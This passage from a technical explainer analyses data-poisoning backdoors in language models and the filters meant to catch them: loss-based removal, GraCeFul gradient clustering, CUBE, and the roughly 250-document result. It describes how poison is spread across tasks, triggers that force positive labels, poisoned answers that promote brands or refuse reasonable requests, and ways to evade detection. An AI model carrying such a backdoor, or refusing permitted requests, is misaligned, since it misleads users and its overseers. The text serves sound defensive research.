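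Grouping examples by task is one possible substitute, but attackers can spread their poison across tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on 756 tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The poisoned examples taught the model to give useless answers whenever a chosen phrase appeared. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the phrase lowered scores on the held-out tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, or 21 per task, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points. In another test, five per task were almost as effective.

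The defender also has to decide which vector represents a text, since a language model computes one for every token (a word or part of a word). There are three common choices:

- The last token's vector can reflect everything before it, but it may mostly encode what the model is about to write next.
- The average over all tokens describes the whole text, but it dilutes a short trigger. If the trigger moves the vectors of two tokens out of 200 and leaves the others alone, the average moves only a hundredth as far.
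- A separate encoder, trained on other data, keeps the attacker from influencing the features but, as with SAGE on images, has never learned the trigger.

Poisoned responses can look like ordinary good answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes AutoPoison, a pipeline that uses another language model to write poisoned examples so that the attacker's content fits in naturally. In one attack, the responses mention something the attacker wants to promote, and a model trained on them learns to do the same. In the other, the model learns to refuse reasonable requests. A reviewer has little reason to flag a single response that recommends a brand or declines a question. The harm comes from the pattern across many examples, which a filter would have to distinguish from the many harmless patterns in the data.

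### Removing the examples with the highest loss

Wan and colleagues also tested a filter that needs neither classes nor clusters. They wanted the phrase "James Bond" to make a three-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct judge any text positively. They trained the model on ten datasets with about 500 examples each. They took 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond, labelled them positive, and spread them over five of these datasets. After ten epochs, the model misclassified an average of 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond across 13 tasks it had not trained on.

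The attackers chose texts that mention the phrase often and that another model rates as strongly negative. For an example x, the score was

φ(x) = Norm(number of mentions) − Norm(p),

where p is the probability that the other model gives to "positive", and Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. This makes the poison effective, because the network can fit the label only by giving the phrase a strong positive weight. It also makes the poison conspicuous, because a text with a low p has a high loss under the label "positive".

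The filter trains the model for two epochs, computes the loss of every training example and removes the examples with the highest losses. To catch half the poisoned examples, it had to remove 6.3% of the training set, or a little over 300 examples, of which 50 were poisoned. Retraining on the rest lowered the misclassification rate to 35.2% and reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 3.0 percentage points.

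The result depends heavily on when the defender measures the loss, and the defender cannot tell which epoch is best. Using a model that had not yet trained on the data, the defender had to remove 22.4% of the training set to catch half the poison. After six epochs, the defender had to remove 53.2%, slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had already learned the poison.

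Stopping training after two epochs worked about as well as the filter. The misclassification rate was then 21.4%, and accuracy was 4.5 points lower than after ten epochs. Both defences worked because this model learned the poison more slowly than the clean data, unlike the image classifiers in the Anti-Backdoor Learning tests.

Wan and colleagues tested the filter only on poisoned examples with wrong labels. They also built poisoned examples with correct labels, using positive texts that a model mistakes for negative ones. One hundred of these raised the misclassification rate to 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. These texts probably have a fairly high loss too, but so would many clean examples that are hard to classify.

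### Clustering gradients

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, propose GraCeFul, which clusters examples by their gradients and does not first train the model on the poisoned data. They tested it on question answering, where the attacker appends a sentence with a malicious link to each correct answer. GraCeFul works as follows:

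1. For each example, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output layer, the matrix that turns the last representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and keeps the lowest 1/64 of them.
3. It reduces the result to 32 dimensions with PCA.
4. It divides all the examples into two clusters by the angles between their vectors and deletes the smaller cluster.

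The output layer of Llama-2-7B, the main test model, has about 131 million entries. After the second step, about two million remain, which take up 8 megabytes per example at standard precision. Wu and colleagues say the method's two main limits are that it uses a lot of memory and that the defender needs access to the model's weights.

On four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned, GraCeFul and CUBE both lowered the attack success rate to 0% in every test. The table gives results for a word trigger. Its third column is calculated from the published detection scores.

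| Dataset | Poison found by CUBE | Clean examples removed by CUBE | Poison found by GraCeFul | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, CUBE | Accuracy, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 22% | 87.4% | 47.2% | 38.1% | 45.7% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 35% | 100% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| NQ | 100% | 10% | 99.4% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| CoQA | 100% | 44% | 100% | 70.7% | 66.9% | 71.9% |

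CUBE discarded about two thirds of the clean examples on NQ with a sentence trigger. Clean questions and answers evidently form several clusters, and CUBE keeps only the largest cluster when there are no labels to separate them. GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples in any of these tests. It was also faster on CoQA, taking 40 minutes compared with 114 for CUBE.

Wu and colleagues attribute the separation to a difference in how models learn backdoors, which they say shows up at low frequencies. A simpler explanation may be enough. The gradient for the output layer is

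Σₜ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ,

summed over the tokens of the response. Here pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model gives to every token, yₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the representation at that position. Every poisoned response ends with the same sentence, so the same rows of the matrix receive large values in every poisoned example. The answers themselves are often only a few words long, which leaves the shared sentence as most of the response.

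If this explanation is right, GraCeFul detects repeated output rather than the trigger, and an attacker who varied the malicious text would be harder to catch. The cosine transform itself may also matter little. In its standard form it preserves the angles between vectors, so only discarding the higher frequencies can change the clusters. Wu and colleagues varied the layer and the clustering algorithm in their ablations, but not the transform. K-means worked as well as the algorithm they chose, while gradients from the first layer failed, leaving attack success rates between 60% and 99%.

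The 0% success rates may also be underestimates. Wu and colleagues count a response only if it matches the expected text exactly, and they describe their rates as lower bounds. On WebQA, GraCeFul missed about one in eight poisoned examples, so more than 1% of the remaining data was poisoned.

Because GraCeFul always makes two clusters and deletes the smaller, it would also delete part of a clean dataset. Each test used a single kind of task with short answers. In a mixture of translation, code and conversation, the clusters might split by task, and GraCeFul could then delete all the code.

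### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

In all the successful tests described in this section, at least 1% of the data was poisoned, but an attacker may need far less. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly, Rando and colleagues) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. Larger models train on more data, so the same 250 documents make up a smaller share of it.

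A model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter (a common rule of thumb), has a training set of 260 billion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and the 250 poisoned ones are about one in a million. For a model twice the size, trained by the same rule, they would be about one in two million.

A filter with a false-removal rate of 1% would discard 2.6 million clean documents from this set to find at most 250 poisoned ones. The false-removal rate would have to be about one in a million for even half of the discarded documents to be poisoned. None of the experiments described so far measures error rates that small.

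Detection also becomes harder. The table uses the earlier calculations to show the distance needed between the clean and poisoned means when there are 250 poisoned examples in a class of 5,000 images and among 260 million documents. The calculations assume 4,096-dimensional representations and clean data with a standard deviation of σ in every direction.

| Requirement | 5,000 images | 260 million documents |
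|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of Tran and colleagues (without the finite-sample correction) | 11σ | 2,500σ |
| Poison visible above random variation in the covariance | 4.4σ | 64σ |

The second requirement grows more slowly because a larger sample has less random variation. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the required distance grows with the fourth root of the dataset size. In real text, where natural differences dominate, the poisoned examples would have to stand out even more.

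Density-based clustering depends less on the poison fraction, since 250 similar documents can form a dense group in a dataset of any size. But web text also contains many licence notices, templates and near-copies that form dense groups, and the defender would have to tell the poisoned group from these. Dividing the data by source could raise the poison fraction in some subsets if most of the poison came from a few websites, but not if the attacker had spread the documents evenly.

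Filtering is more realistic for fine-tuning datasets, which are much smaller than the general text a model trains on earlier, in pretraining. In a set of 5,000 examples like the one Wan and colleagues used, 250 poisoned examples would be 5%. However, filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove documents the model has already learned from in pretraining.
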